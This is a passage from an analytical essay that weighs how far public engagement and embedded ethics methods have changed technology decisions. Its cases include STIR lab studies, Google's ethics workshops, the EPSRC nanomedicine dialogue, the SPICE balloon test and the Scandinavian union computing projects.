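The contrast between users and non-users of the protocol is the most striking result in the project, and it is not a fluke. If the 20 laboratories with changes had been a random selection from the 30, the chance that all eight non-users would have missed out is about one in 130,000. (Some investigators studied two laboratories, so the cases are not fully independent, but this would not explain away a gap of that size.)

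A bigger worry than chance is that nobody assigned the protocol at random. An investigator in a friendly laboratory could go through the four boxes with scientists every week, while one who met with suspicion might have had to drop the exercise. The friendly laboratories might have been more willing to change even without the protocol. Investigators who believed in the method were also more likely to use it, and perhaps more likely to see its effects.

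The result of zero out of eight is odd, because laboratories adjust their procedures all the time and nearly all of those eight must have changed something over 12 weeks. Their investigators presumably had no record connecting a change to their own presence. A weekly sheet of decisions makes such connections much easier to find, so the protocol may have increased the number of changes that investigators noticed as well as the number that happened.

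The investigators were in effect reporting on their own influence, which Schuurbiers openly acknowledges is hard. When the Delft student found an error in his calculations, Schuurbiers asked whether their conversations had helped. The student thought they had, but preparing a talk for a work meeting at the same time had also made him think. Most of the changes in these studies probably had similarly mixed causes.

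Unlike the Dutch workshops, Schuurbiers's study had a comparison group of four other students, who had only the opening and closing interviews. But each belonged to the same research group as one of the students he followed, so they could have picked up ideas from a colleague or heard his talk. The article does not systematically compare how much the two groups changed. A trial would be much more convincing if it randomly chose which laboratories used the protocol and had someone else check the notebooks.

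Regular conversations about decisions probably did change some of those decisions. The examples are specific, several participants described the connection unprompted, and the mechanism is plausible. But the figure of 100% for frequent users is unlikely to hold in laboratories that had not agreed to take part.

### Guests in the laboratory

STIR largely solved the Dutch workshops' lack of a decision point by accepting strict limits on what the investigator could ask for. Fisher let the scientists decide whether to act on the issues raised. Schuurbiers notes that the investigator is a guest who depends on the hosts' goodwill and so can't push criticism far enough to spoil the relationship. If the two sides disagree strongly about values, the investigator has no authority to overrule the scientists.

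The limits also applied to the scientists. Most participants were doctoral students whose supervisors had given them their project and often their materials. One laboratory director told an investigator, "We don't really make decisions around here." Fisher and Guston treat such remarks as evidence of a misconception that the protocol corrects, and participants did often come to see that they made more decisions than they had thought. But they were deciding how to carry out a project after others had already decided to pursue it.

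Schuurbiers tried to address that larger question with a student in Arizona, who had just argued that policy should follow what most people think. He asked what the student would do if most people, as in Europe, did not want genetic modification. The student said he would probably not quit his job but would look for a different approach, and added, "I guess, I don't know." This is close to Schot's second-order learning, and Schuurbiers found more of it than van Merkerk's workshops had produced. The visible changes to practice, however, came from the narrower conversations about safety and efficiency, and by his own account the value of second-order learning lay elsewhere.

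Stavrianakis argues that this was built into the design. Fisher wanted to "give the lie" to the belief that social scientists slow research down, so the project's success depended on its being useful to the laboratory. The investigator could help scientists reflect on their work but could not bring in a problem of his own, and in Stavrianakis's view the method reinforced the norms scientists already had. A synthetic biologist in Basel told Stavrianakis about a pig whose makers had engineered it to glow because it was fun. When Stavrianakis asked if such work needed any further justification, the biologist said no and left.

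The reply to this criticism is that laboratories would not have admitted a less accommodating investigator. Fisher's project had access to 30 laboratories because it did not threaten them. The criticism and the reply can both be right. If they are, the method can improve decisions that scientists are already willing to reconsider, but it can do little about the rest.

The people who handle municipal waste, the affected community, never took part in the discussion of nanomaterials. Calling midstream modulation a form of public engagement with science, as Wynne (2011) does in *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, therefore stretches the term. An investigator can ask a scientist which people might be harmed, but the answer will depend on what the two of them happen to know.

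### The same method in a company

Universities are an easy place to try this because they have no product to sell. In *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) tried the method at DSM, a Dutch chemicals and nutrition company with more than 22,000 employees. Beginning in October 2009, Flipse held 12 interviews with each of five researchers developing a way to make an industrial ingredient with microbes instead of from petroleum. He added an economic perspective to the protocol's social and technical ones because business reasons affected so many of the decisions.

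In the published example, the business department had stopped a geneticist from presenting a poster at a scientific conference. In late October he and Flipse discussed the reasons for presenting: his own reputation, useful comments from other scientists, and a feeling that science ought to benefit from the team's discoveries. They then considered why the company might prefer to stay quiet. The geneticist decided to lobby for the next year's conference. By late January he had permission to speak, and he now argued instead that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a competing one.

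Flipse and colleagues present this as the full sequence, from an unnoticed influence to a deliberate choice. The change in behaviour was real, and the geneticist evidently understood his employer better. But Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader, so his intervention may have won the permission. The decision also concerned publicity and left the process and the product unchanged.

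Most of the other changes were similar. One researcher organised a symposium for colleagues on how to communicate results, including sustainability. Another set out to collect figures, including environmental ones, to persuade managers to use a particular machine. These researchers had learned the useful skill of making social considerations count inside a company, but they applied it to sustainability, which the company already favoured. The project had aimed from the start to replace a petrochemical product with a more sustainable one. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the conversations had turned up a reason to stop.

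The study does show that a company can tolerate the method. At first, four of the five researchers saw the interviews as an extra task, but by the end all five saw them as part of the job. However, DSM had chosen the group, and the researchers gave these answers to the man who had interviewed them for three months.

### Later trials and a shorter version at Google

STIR is still in use. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) applied it to early-career scientists in a large German project on the pandemic. Four of the five participants finished; the other left after five weeks for lack of time. Most of the reported changes were in awareness. One participant first listed project partners and companies as stakeholders, and after the 12 weeks added anyone in a public space. Such before-and-after interviews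 are hard to interpret because participants who have spent three months answering questions about society have a fair idea of what the interviewer hopes to hear.

Yaddanapudi and colleagues mention artificial intelligence among the fields where researchers have used STIR. A much larger effort at Google used workshops instead. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) review more than 70 ethics workshops that they and others ran for the company's product and research teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Not all the teams worked on AI. The workshops lasted a day or two because the organisers thought that placing someone in a team for months might be impractical in a company.

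The facilitators first wrote a scenario about the future effects of the team's own technology. Engineers then played users, regulators, hostile actors and affected communities, discussed which values were at stake, and drew up commitments. The most useful finding is that when a team wrote these commitments into its ordinary planning documents, the facilitators saw signs of continued attention in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. Van Merkerk had similarly argued in Utrecht for tying such activities to decision-making.

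The workshops also ran into predictable obstacles. Some engineers passed responsibility on with remarks such as "that's a policy decision". Teams close to a launch tended to postpone taking part, even though the questions were most pressing then. Participation was voluntary, so these obstacles arose even among willing teams.

Lange and colleagues do not claim to have measured outcomes. They relied on facilitators' notes, interviews and some unsystematic follow-up, and several of them worked for Google. Continued attention to a commitment also does not show that a design changed. The role-play is a weak substitute for the affected community, because an engineer playing a resident or a patient can raise only the objections that an engineer can imagine.

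### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The Arizona centre's other experiment involved members of the public. In March 2008 the centre and its partner universities convened panels of citizens at six sites, in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. They adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which a small group of lay people studies a subject, questions experts and writes a report with recommendations. The subject was human enhancement, which means using nanotechnology together with biology, computing and brain science to give people abilities beyond those of a healthy person. Little of this technology existed yet, so the citizens were involved early in its development.

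The organisers selected the panellists from volunteers, aiming to roughly match the local population, and paid them for their time, as Guston and Sarewitz had suggested. Everyone received the same background document. Each panel met for a weekend, took part in typed online sessions that linked the six sites and gave access to experts, and met for a second weekend to write its own report. Seventy-four people completed the process.

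The panels wrote separate reports but agreed on a good deal. They wanted treating illness to come before enhancement, doubted that existing regulation was adequate, and asked for fair access and better public information. The organisers surveyed the panellists before and after the forum. According to the report by Patrick Hamlett, Michael Cobb and Guston, the share who were at least somewhat certain of the benefits of enhancement fell from roughly four in five to two in three.

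That is a drop of about ten people, which shows that some panellists became more cautious. The agreement among six panels makes it less likely that one persuasive speaker caused the change. But all six had read the same document, and its choice of topics and emphasis could have moved them in the same direction. The questionnaires can't separate the effect of the reading from that of the discussion.

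The 2003 law named citizens' panels and consensus conferences as ways to bring public input into the federal nanotechnology programme, but it did not require any agency to respond to their recommendations. In Denmark, a board created by parliament ran the conferences, so the reports at least had an obvious recipient. The US forum was a university research project, and its organisers had to look for an audience afterwards. Guston later defended the forum largely for building the country's capacity to hold such exercises, which is a reasonable aim but different from changing the technology.

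The forum is therefore at level 1. Even a sympathetic official might have struggled to take it further, because human enhancement was a label for many lines of research in different laboratories, funded by different agencies and companies. No single person was about to decide whether it should go ahead.

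## A British research funder's public dialogue and its halted balloon test

In the spring of 2008, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes British government money to university researchers, had £15 million for nanotechnology in healthcare and consulted members of the public before choosing which uses to support. Citizens' panels in the United States had just written reports that no agency had to answer. A few years later, EPSRC withheld the money for a balloon experiment until a panel had considered what the experiment was for and who ought to know about it. Unlike the Dutch workshops and the US forum, both exercises were tied to a decision and involved somebody with the authority to act on the advice.

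### Six medical uses and eight meetings

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, advised EPSRC on nanotechnology. In *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he wrote that the original plan was for a funding call about healthcare in general, which consultation would narrow down. Academics, doctors and industry representatives then helped produce a list of six possible uses. A committee that advised EPSRC on social and ethical questions strongly supported asking the public as well.

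The research firm BMRB ran the dialogue in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. In each city, a demographically balanced group of 22 lay people met twice, for a total of 88 participants and eight meetings. According to another of Jones's posts, *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, scientists and social scientists took part in every workshop. EPSRC staff also attended, which many participants saw as a sign that the council was serious.

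| Use of nanotechnology | What participants thought | In the funding call? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | Ranked first, because people could use the information to change how they live | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Ranked second, because treatments for serious diseases would have fewer side effects | Yes |
| Surfaces that kill microbes | Some benefits, but a lower priority | No |
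| Materials that help the body regrow tissue | Some benefits, but a lower priority | No |
| Discovery of new drugs | A lower priority, partly because drug companies seemed likely to benefit | No |
| Devices that diagnose and treat automatically | The most misgivings, because patients would lose control | No |

Scientists call the last of these "theranostics", and many were excited about it. The public thought it meant "giving over too much control to a gadget", Jones told the journalist Zoe Corbyn for *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* (2008). In *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), an article for *Nature Nanotechnology*, Jones notes that the participants still strongly supported medical nanotechnology and worried that too much caution would make the field stagnate. They also wanted public spending on science to produce public benefits.

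About a dozen experts on EPSRC's nanotechnology advisory team made the final recommendation, and they chose the public's top two uses, diagnosis and drug delivery. There are 15 ways to pick two uses from six, so the match is unlikely to be pure coincidence. But the experts may have had their own reasons for the same choice. *Special deliveries get smaller* (Corbyn, 2008) described both areas as "currently buzzing worldwide" when the call came out. The best evidence of public influence is that theranostics was not chosen despite the scientists' enthusiasm for it, together with Jones's remark that the public had given EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious". It is more plausible that the dialogue confirmed diagnosis and drug delivery and counted against theranostics than that the public chose those two uses.

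Jones sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he had some interest in its success. If the advisers had written down their own ranking before seeing the public's, it would be much easier to tell what the dialogue changed.

The headline on Corbyn's article also exaggerated the result. Liam Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied in a letter that the council still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. Jones added in *What the public think about nanomedicine* that the call's total funding had not changed. The dialogue probably influenced how EPSRC divided the funding for this one call, which places it at level 2 on the scale of outcomes.

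### From the call to the funded projects

Jack Stilgoe, then a researcher at the think tank Demos, told Corbyn that the test would come later, "when we see how different the research projects actually look". In 2009, EPSRC announced ten projects worth £16.5 million. The amounts listed in Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* (2009) add up to £13.3 million, probably because the list leaves out some partner universities' shares. Five projects, listed at a total of £6.4 million, were for detecting or monitoring disease. The other five, listed at £6.9 million, were for treatment, mostly by getting drugs to the right part of the body.

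The projects stayed within the two areas the public preferred, but diagnosis got no more money than drug delivery despite ranking higher. That the projects stayed within those areas is weak evidence of public influence, since any call limited to two areas will produce projects in them. A better test is whether the projects reflected the participants' reasons.

MedicalSearch's *$5 million to be allocated for nanotech healthcare research* links the public consultation to the priorities for selecting projects, which included prevention, patients' control, and affordability for health services. EPSRC had also promised to pass the participants' concerns on to applicants and reviewers. One winning project was a device that would let people with HIV monitor the virus themselves and visit a doctor less often, according to Imperial College London's *Point-of-care nanosensors for HIV diagnosis and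 monitoring* (2009). A Southampton project on quick blood tests included social scientists, who would study whether people took up the test.

The HIV device is very close to what the participants had asked for. But its developers could have proposed it for purely medical reasons, and there is no record of engineers changing a design after reading about the dialogue. A Swansea project on blood clots even listed "theranostic" among its applications, although the project was to build a detector. The evidence that the dialogue influenced which projects EPSRC selected is stronger than the evidence that it influenced how anybody designed them, which would be level 3.

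### A stage gate for a balloon

The balloon experiment was part of a project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Its researchers wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Cooling the Earth this way is a form of geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate to reduce global warming.

SPICE came out of a "sandpit" that EPSRC and two other research councils held in March 2010. Researchers at a sandpit spend five days forming teams and inventing projects, which then compete for a fixed amount of money. Most of SPICE was modelling and laboratory work, but about a tenth of the budget was for an outdoor test. A tethered balloon would lift a hose one kilometre, and the hose would spray roughly enough water to fill a child's paddling pool. A working system would need to reach about 20 kilometres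 and spray reflective particles. As Stilgoe recounts in *Experiment Earth* (2015), one of the sandpit's mentors suggested the test, and the engineers who would have to carry it out doubted its scientific value. The test was meant partly to attract public attention.

People worried about where the test might lead. Someone outside the project told Stilgoe that "it was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". Almost nobody thought the water or the balloon would do any harm, and two university ethics committees approved the plans, one on the grounds that the project involved no animals or human subjects.

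To deal with this kind of worry, EPSRC borrowed the stage gate from companies that develop new products. A project stops at an agreed point and gets money for the next stage only if reviewers find that it meets a set of criteria. Companies usually ask whether a product works and will sell. For SPICE, EPSRC added questions about the purpose of the research and what other people thought of it. According to Parkhill and Pidgeon, EPSRC held back the money for the balloon on the advice of peer reviewers.

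The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society, as a presentation published by the National Academies shows. Its job was to recommend whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions, as Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains. The research councils kept the final decision. When the panel met in June 2011, it reached these verdicts:

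| Criterion | Verdict | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks, and they are manageable and acceptable | Pass | None |
| The test complies with regulations | Pass | None |
| The team communicates the project's nature and purpose clearly | Pass pending | Write a communications strategy, commit to two-way communication, and prepare for "sticky questions" |
| The team describes possible applications and effects, and has a way to keep reviewing them | Pass pending | Set out milestones and unanswered questions, and review the literature on risks, including social and ethical ones |
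| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think | Pass pending | Identify stakeholders, talk to them, and make sure the main ones know about the test |

The last three criteria went well beyond a safety review, but they required the team to do certain work and did not set a level of opposition that would stop the test. A team could consult its stakeholders, find that most objected, and still meet the fifth criterion.

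SPICE consulted members of the public, with help from social scientists on another geoengineering project. Pidgeon (2013) reports that almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. A funder that asked only about the test would have heard approval and missed the participants' deep reluctance about the technology.

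### Why the balloon never flew

The order of events helps separate the causes. On 7 September 2011 the panel's chair, Phil Macnaghten, advised EPSRC to postpone the test until the team had finished the outstanding work and the panel had assessed it. A week later the team, encouraged by EPSRC, announced the test anyway at the British Science Festival. Reporters compared the test to an artificial volcano.

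On 23 September the team gave EPSRC two pieces of news. Campaign groups were likely to send a letter of objection, and there was a patent application for a system to deliver particles into the atmosphere. The application named two SPICE researchers and Peter Davidson, an inventor who had been a mentor at the sandpit and had filed it three days before the sandpit began. At a meeting that day, EPSRC and its advisers decided to postpone the test. (Davidson had disclosed his earlier work with the engineers and stayed out of key decisions, and EPSRC's later review found no evidence that anyone had used their position for personal gain.)

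The journal *Nature* reported the postponement as a response to the campaigners. Stilgoe points out that the research councils made the decision before they received the campaigners' letter, so the letter itself can't have caused it, though the councils may have acted because they expected one. The panel gave its advice before both the letter and the news of the patent, and EPSRC said it delayed the test because it needed to talk to stakeholders. But EPSRC had let the public announcement go ahead after getting that advice. The gate was probably the main reason for the postponement, while the patent and the coming letter made it more urgent.

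The panel had asked for a delay, but Matt Watson, the scientist who led SPICE, decided in April 2012 to cancel the test. Watson wrote that the patent application had caused him "significant discomfort". Some of the engineers had also come to worry about setting a precedent for outdoor tests when no rules governed them. The campaigners had raised similar concerns, which many people inside the project shared by then.

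The gate contributed indirectly by giving the team time to think about these problems. It also helped reveal the patent, which came up while the team was preparing for the panel's difficult questions. But *Governing science and technology responsibly*, Durham University's submission to the REF, the national assessment of university research, overstates the case in saying that applying the researchers' framework led to the trial being withdrawn. Universities write these submissions to show their impact. Stilgoe's more detailed account is also connected to the process, because EPSRC funded his work with SPICE and he collaborated with Macnaghten.

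SPICE reached level 2, and the evidence is stronger than for the healthcare dialogue because the panel put its advice in writing before the decision. Whether cancelling the test was a good outcome is less clear. One engineer argued that if a balloon and pipe were physically impossible, it would be better to find out now than in 20 years. Campaigners thought that nobody would run such a test hoping it would fail, and that a success would mainly serve as an advertisement. David Keith, a geoengineering researcher, objected that the test aimed to make delivery cheaper when it was already cheap, and that the serious problems were the environmental risks and who would be in control. These objections have some force, because the balloon could have revealed very little about the effects of cooling the planet and so would have done little to ease the Collingridge dilemma.

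### What lies beyond the funder

EPSRC had the most control before it handed over the money, when it could decide what to fund, hold back part of a grant and attach conditions to the rest. Its control over medical nanotechnology weakened as the work approached the market, where the participants' question about who benefits would matter most.

For the second stage, EPSRC had planned to spend about another £15 million on the two to four most promising projects, and hoped that others would then pay to bring them into clinics. Instead, in 2011 EPSRC and the Technology Strategy Board, a government agency that supported business innovation, offered up to £9 million for projects led by companies (Nanowerk, *UK $15m grant competition for nanotechnology enabled healthcare projects*, 2011). The competition kept the two areas chosen in 2008, but only two of the winning projects had university partners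 with money from the first stage (Building Better Healthcare, *£6.5m funding boost for nanoscale technologies*). Firms such as Johnson Matthey and Sharp led the winning projects (Nanowerk, 2012). A firm that pays for development can drop a device that patients want if it won't make money, or sell it at a price that health services can't afford, and the public dialogue gave nobody a right to object.

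A funder could keep some influence by attaching conditions to its grants, for example on prices or on who may use a patent. SPICE came closest to this after the patent dispute, when its researchers and their universities changed their agreement so that nobody on the team could claim intellectual property from the project's research. The new agreement could not cover Davidson's application, which he had filed before SPICE existed. It was also an exception to EPSRC's normal policy of encouraging researchers to exploit their results commercially.

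Other funders and researchers can pursue work that one funder has declined. During roughly the same years, the European Union's research programme had a separate spending category for theranostics, as Wilkins (2011) shows in *Nanomedicine*. In geoengineering, two projects went ahead without having to pass EPSRC's gate. In 2011, researchers released smoke from a ship in the eastern Pacific to study clouds. They did not at first describe this as relevant to geoengineering, though the project's leader later called the results a "proof of concept" for cooling the planet by brightening clouds. In 2012, a Canadian company put more than 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea, officially to help salmon.

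Even EPSRC's 2008 choice was not permanent. In 2025 it gave £10 million to a nanomedicine programme that includes theranostics, according to King's College London's *Revolutionary nanotechnology programme aims to transform future healthcare* (2025). But the word now has a different meaning. Ridler (2025) describes theranostics as using radioactive substances to find cancer cells and then destroy them, which is different from an implant that adjusts a patient's treatment by itself. The new programme therefore doesn't show that EPSRC overruled the public, but it does show that a verdict on a named technology can settle little once researchers start using the name for something else.

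### What the council kept

The council turned some of this experience into policy in its Framework for Responsible Innovation, which Macnaghten (2020), in *The Making of Responsible Innovation*, dates to 2013. Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) quote Stilgoe and his colleagues' definition of responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation". Responsible innovation has similar aims to CTA and RTTA.

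A general expectation of this kind is easier to maintain than a dialogue before each decision or a panel that can delay funding. Jones said in 2008 that he did not expect EPSRC to consult the public on every funding decision, because the process had been expensive and slow. EPSRC spent a year consulting "many academic, industry and policy experts" for its 2023 health strategy, according to its *Healthcare Technologies Strategy Engagement Events Summary Notes* (2024). These are much the same groups that it had consulted in 2008 before it turned to the public. The 2025 nanomedicine programme plans to involve patients and communities, but as part of research that EPSRC has already agreed to fund.

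In 2026 the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which had helped to fund SPICE, published a public dialogue on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. It plans to develop a framework for such research with the government and the scientists it funds (NERC, 2026). Those scientists' projects are modelling studies, and UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* rules out any deployment as part of the research. The participants in the dialogue could therefore influence the rules for later work, but they had no outdoor test to approve or stop.

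## Trade unions and workplace computing in Scandinavia

In 1971 Norway's largest union began its own research into computers. In 1977 Norwegian workers won a legal right to take part in designing the systems that planned and controlled their work, whereas the people EPSRC consulted had no right to be asked again. In the 1980s, graphic workers from the Nordic countries went further and helped to design newspaper software.

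Computing is a general-purpose technology, and in the 1970s employers were still working out how to use it. The people it affected were also much better placed to take part than the patients missing from the Dutch workshops. Workers stood to lose their skills or their jobs, so they had a reason to attend, and they had unions to speak for them.

### The metalworkers' own research

Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center, had designed the programming language Simula with Ole-Johan Dahl. He did not want such tools to benefit only owners and employers, and in 1967 he began lecturing to trade unionists. Around the same time, local union branches were asking the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union for advice about machine tools that ran on coded instructions. According to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas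 and Hegna, 2009), the union's congress resolved in 1970 to resist systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". If managers would not cooperate, the union would carry out its own studies and demand that managers consider the results.

The union asked the state research council for money to build up as much knowledge as the employers had. The industry's employers tried to move the project to an institute they were more comfortable with, but the union refused. Political pressure also helped the union. In an interview quoted in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (Bansler and Kraft, 1994), Nygaard recalled that the council had been warned that many members of parliament would want an explanation if it turned the union down. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls the project the first major Norwegian research project that a union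 ran without employers.

The original plan was to study the planning and control systems then coming into factories and write reports on them. Within months Nygaard feared that the reports would sit unread on shop stewards' shelves. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined results as actions by the union or its branches to gain more influence over computing. A report was useful only if it led to such action. By that standard, the Dutch lab-on-a-chip workshops would have produced almost no results.

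The researchers then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing. From the summer of 1972, union members at four companies used it to investigate their workplaces, with help from outside experts and company staff. The group at a weapons factory in Kongsberg evaluated a new control system, and the group at a bicycle factory in Sandnes examined the planning of a new production building, among other things. Of the other two groups, one drew up an action programme on company policy and the other assessed its firm's organisation, control systems and working conditions. About 120 people had helped produce the project's reports by the time it ended in 1973.

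Elgsaas and Hegna name no system that a company redesigned because of these studies, so by their account the local work reached level 1, learning. Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who worked on a similar project, is more positive in *Users and computers* (1996). He says the Norwegian project and its Swedish and Danish successors produced concrete examples of outcomes that differed from what management would have reached alone.

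### From a tyre factory to national law

The project's clearest effects came after it ended. In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard to help it negotiate. The two sides signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and a part in the design, introduction and use of such systems. Less than a year later, the national union and employers' confederations agreed on a similar framework, and the government made its own agreement with public sector unions.

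Parliament then wrote the principle into section 12 of the Working Environment Act, adopted in 1977. Employers had to keep workers and their representatives informed about planning and control systems, including planned changes. Workers were to get the training they needed to understand the systems, and were to "take part in designing them". The section applied to every enterprise in Norway and covered systems with or without computers. By November 1980, technology agreements covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces, according to *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, a newspaper report on a New Zealand seminar where Nygaard spoke.

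This is level 3, a change to a rule that governs design, and it reached much further than a change to one product could have. But the rule covered who took part. It set no requirements for the systems themselves, and its wording gave workers no power to block one.

Elgsaas and Hegna describe the 1975 agreement and section 12 as direct results of the metalworkers' project. Elgsaas had sat on its steering committee, so he was not a neutral judge, but the order of events and the personal connections support him. Torbjørn Berntsen, who led the bill's handling in parliament, had been a local leader of the metalworkers at a shipyard and had close ties to union people involved in the project.

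However, Norway had a Labour government with strong union links, and Sweden and West Germany both passed laws in 1976 giving employees more say in company decisions, so Norway would probably have strengthened workers' rights in some form without the project. The project more likely added the specific right to help design planning and control systems.

### Why the graphic workers wanted their own software

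Swedish unions found that bargaining rights were not enough. Martin explains in *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden* that they first wanted a say in which technologies employers chose. That did not help much when every available system left equally little room for improving the work, so the unions needed to influence design before a system went on sale. Their members knew how to do the job, but the unions lacked the technical expertise to shape design because management controlled nearly all the engineers and research money.

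In 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated a project called UTOPIA, a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and product from the perspective of the quality of work. Computers were taking over the layout of newspaper pages, which had been skilled manual work. The Nordic unions hoped to preserve their members' occupations by developing technology on the workers' terms. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) contrasts the project with Britain and the United States, where unions generally resisted the new technology. About fifteen people took part on behalf of unions with some 120,000 members, and two Swedish public bodies provided most of the money.

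Five graphic workers joined the computer scientists and social researchers. At first the researchers found that ordinary design methods gave users little real influence, so they developed new ones. *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, 2000), written by people who had all worked on UTOPIA, describes a laboratory with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. Colour slides on the wall showed the steps of a task, such as cropping a picture. The workers used these mock-ups to carry out page make-up and image processing, and worked out what they needed as they went along. The group also illustrated possible tools on a graphics workstation and used a box of waxed cards to experiment with ways to divide the work.

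These mock-ups let people criticise a design without reading a technical specification. A typographer who tries to lay out a page can tell that a step is missing or a tool is awkward, even if she could not have listed her requirements in advance. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, mock-ups raise the chance of finding a problem while it is still easy to correct, because they take little work to change.

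The project set requirements for a text and image system that Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, was developing at a cost of about $10 million. The specification covered page make-up and image processing, and treated the computer as a tool for skilled workers instead of a means of controlling them. Requirements that the project published in 1983 also gave unions specific demands to make in negotiations with employers.

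### The trial at Aftonbladet

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out the image-processing part in real production. Conditions were favourable, since the paper was Social Democratic and the supplier was state-owned. The UTOPIA group was supposed to help install the system, define a new organisation of work around it and recommend training. *Aftonbladet* bought the technology but dropped the rest of the plan. According to *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992), management refused to cooperate or adopt the new organisation, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment.

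UTOPIA therefore reached level 3 for one product, because workers helped to specify a system that a newspaper then used. It did not achieve its larger aim of changing how people worked with that system. The journalists' opposition shows that people affected by a technology may want different things. The designers had meant the system to support cooperation between printers and journalists, but the graphic workers' union had initiated the project. A new division of labour could threaten one occupation while protecting another. Martin traces such conflict to how the union movement itself divided workers by occupation.

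Desktop publishing arrived as the project was ending. In 1985, Apple's laser printer and Aldus's PageMaker program let people lay out and print pages from a Macintosh, and page make-up soon moved to standard software on fairly cheap machines. People without a printer's training could use it, which was close to the opposite of what the graphic workers had wanted. Desktop publishing overtook UTOPIA's tools almost completely, but it does not explain why *Aftonbladet* accepted the technology and rejected the proposed organisation of work.

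Kyng says that neither the unions nor the researchers pursued the UTOPIA model further, because the conditions it needed never came about. Lundin reports that the participants blamed the lack of a successor on a lack of cooperation between trade unions. Some of the researchers did adapt to the new market. In a later project with the Danish labour inspectorate, they started from standard software and looked for ways to tailor it.

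### What outlasted the software

Bødker and colleagues write that UTOPIA's main results were experience and methods, more than the tool at *Aftonbladet*. They had an obvious reason to say this, since the tool did not last, but outside evidence supports the claim. By the mid-1990s, Kyng could cite Nokia, which used mock-ups to develop remote controls, and IBM and Lotus, which tested paper versions of an interface before deciding what a program would do. Some of this may have come from outside Scandinavia, since British and US researchers had been developing their own forms of participatory design, the general name for involving users in this way.

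The methods spread partly because they were useful to people who did not share the project's politics. Any company can use a cardboard mock-up of a printer to find out whether customers will like the product. According to Kyng, the Nordic employers' association decided to imitate UTOPIA to make employers less dependent on computer suppliers.

The legal rights lasted because Section 12 applied to planning and control systems in general, so it did not become obsolete when one machine replaced another. A software product has to keep up with its competitors every year, and to do that UTOPIA would have needed a supplier willing to keep investing and newspapers willing to keep buying. This is particularly difficult with general-purpose technologies, because improvements made for other customers, such as cheaper personal computers, can overtake a product carefully designed for one trade.

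Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But about 85% of the Swedish labour force belonged to a union in 1983, and the unions had strong legal rights and political allies. The difference may well show that powerful unions helped workers keep their jobs, without showing that UTOPIA contributed much.

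### Did workplaces change?

In 1992 the US sociologist Philip Kraft and the Danish computer scientist Jørgen Bansler challenged the approach's reputation. They concluded that it had not greatly affected everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces, and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted it.

Much of the evidence came from Danish researchers. Local unions seldom had enough time or knowledge to carry out their own studies, and often relied on one or two enthusiasts. Employees usually joined after management had made the important decisions, and they struggled to identify clear decision points at which to make demands. In four Danish case studies, unions mostly tried to stop or slow new technology because they feared job losses.

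Kraft and Bansler thought the industrial relations system was partly responsible. The Danish cooperation agreement obliged employers to tell workers about planned changes and listen to their response, but gave workers no veto. Strikes were forbidden while a collective agreement was in force. National union leaders had spent decades building a working relationship with employers, which a strategy of independent local challenges put at risk.

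Kyng answered Bansler and Kraft in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). By their account, he accused them of misrepresenting the researchers and offering opinions without evidence. He said the researchers had always known their limits, and quoted a 1987 passage admitting that a local union could not really compete with management's resources. He also insisted that the approach had developed since the early projects.

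Bansler and Kraft replied that their judgement rested on the Danish studies and on their own long-term research. They noted that the same 1987 text had just called the strategy "workable and most useful". They conceded that they had been wrong to write that unions and employers' organisations funded the early projects and cut the money when the work became too challenging, because the money had come from governments. However, their interviews support the broader point that union leaders had become less enthusiastic. Pelle Ehn, UTOPIA's project leader, said that the Swedish union confederation gave the project only lukewarm support and had already begun to criticise the researchers.

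Kyng's list of achievements does not really contradict his critics. It describes changes in knowledge and rules, whereas Kraft and Bansler were asking about the systems and jobs that resulted. Kyng writes that before the projects, unions thought technology had one best solution and left it to management. Afterwards they saw it as something to negotiate over. They also had technology agreements, and for 13 years, 300 to 500 people a year in Denmark took a week-long course on computers and local union work.

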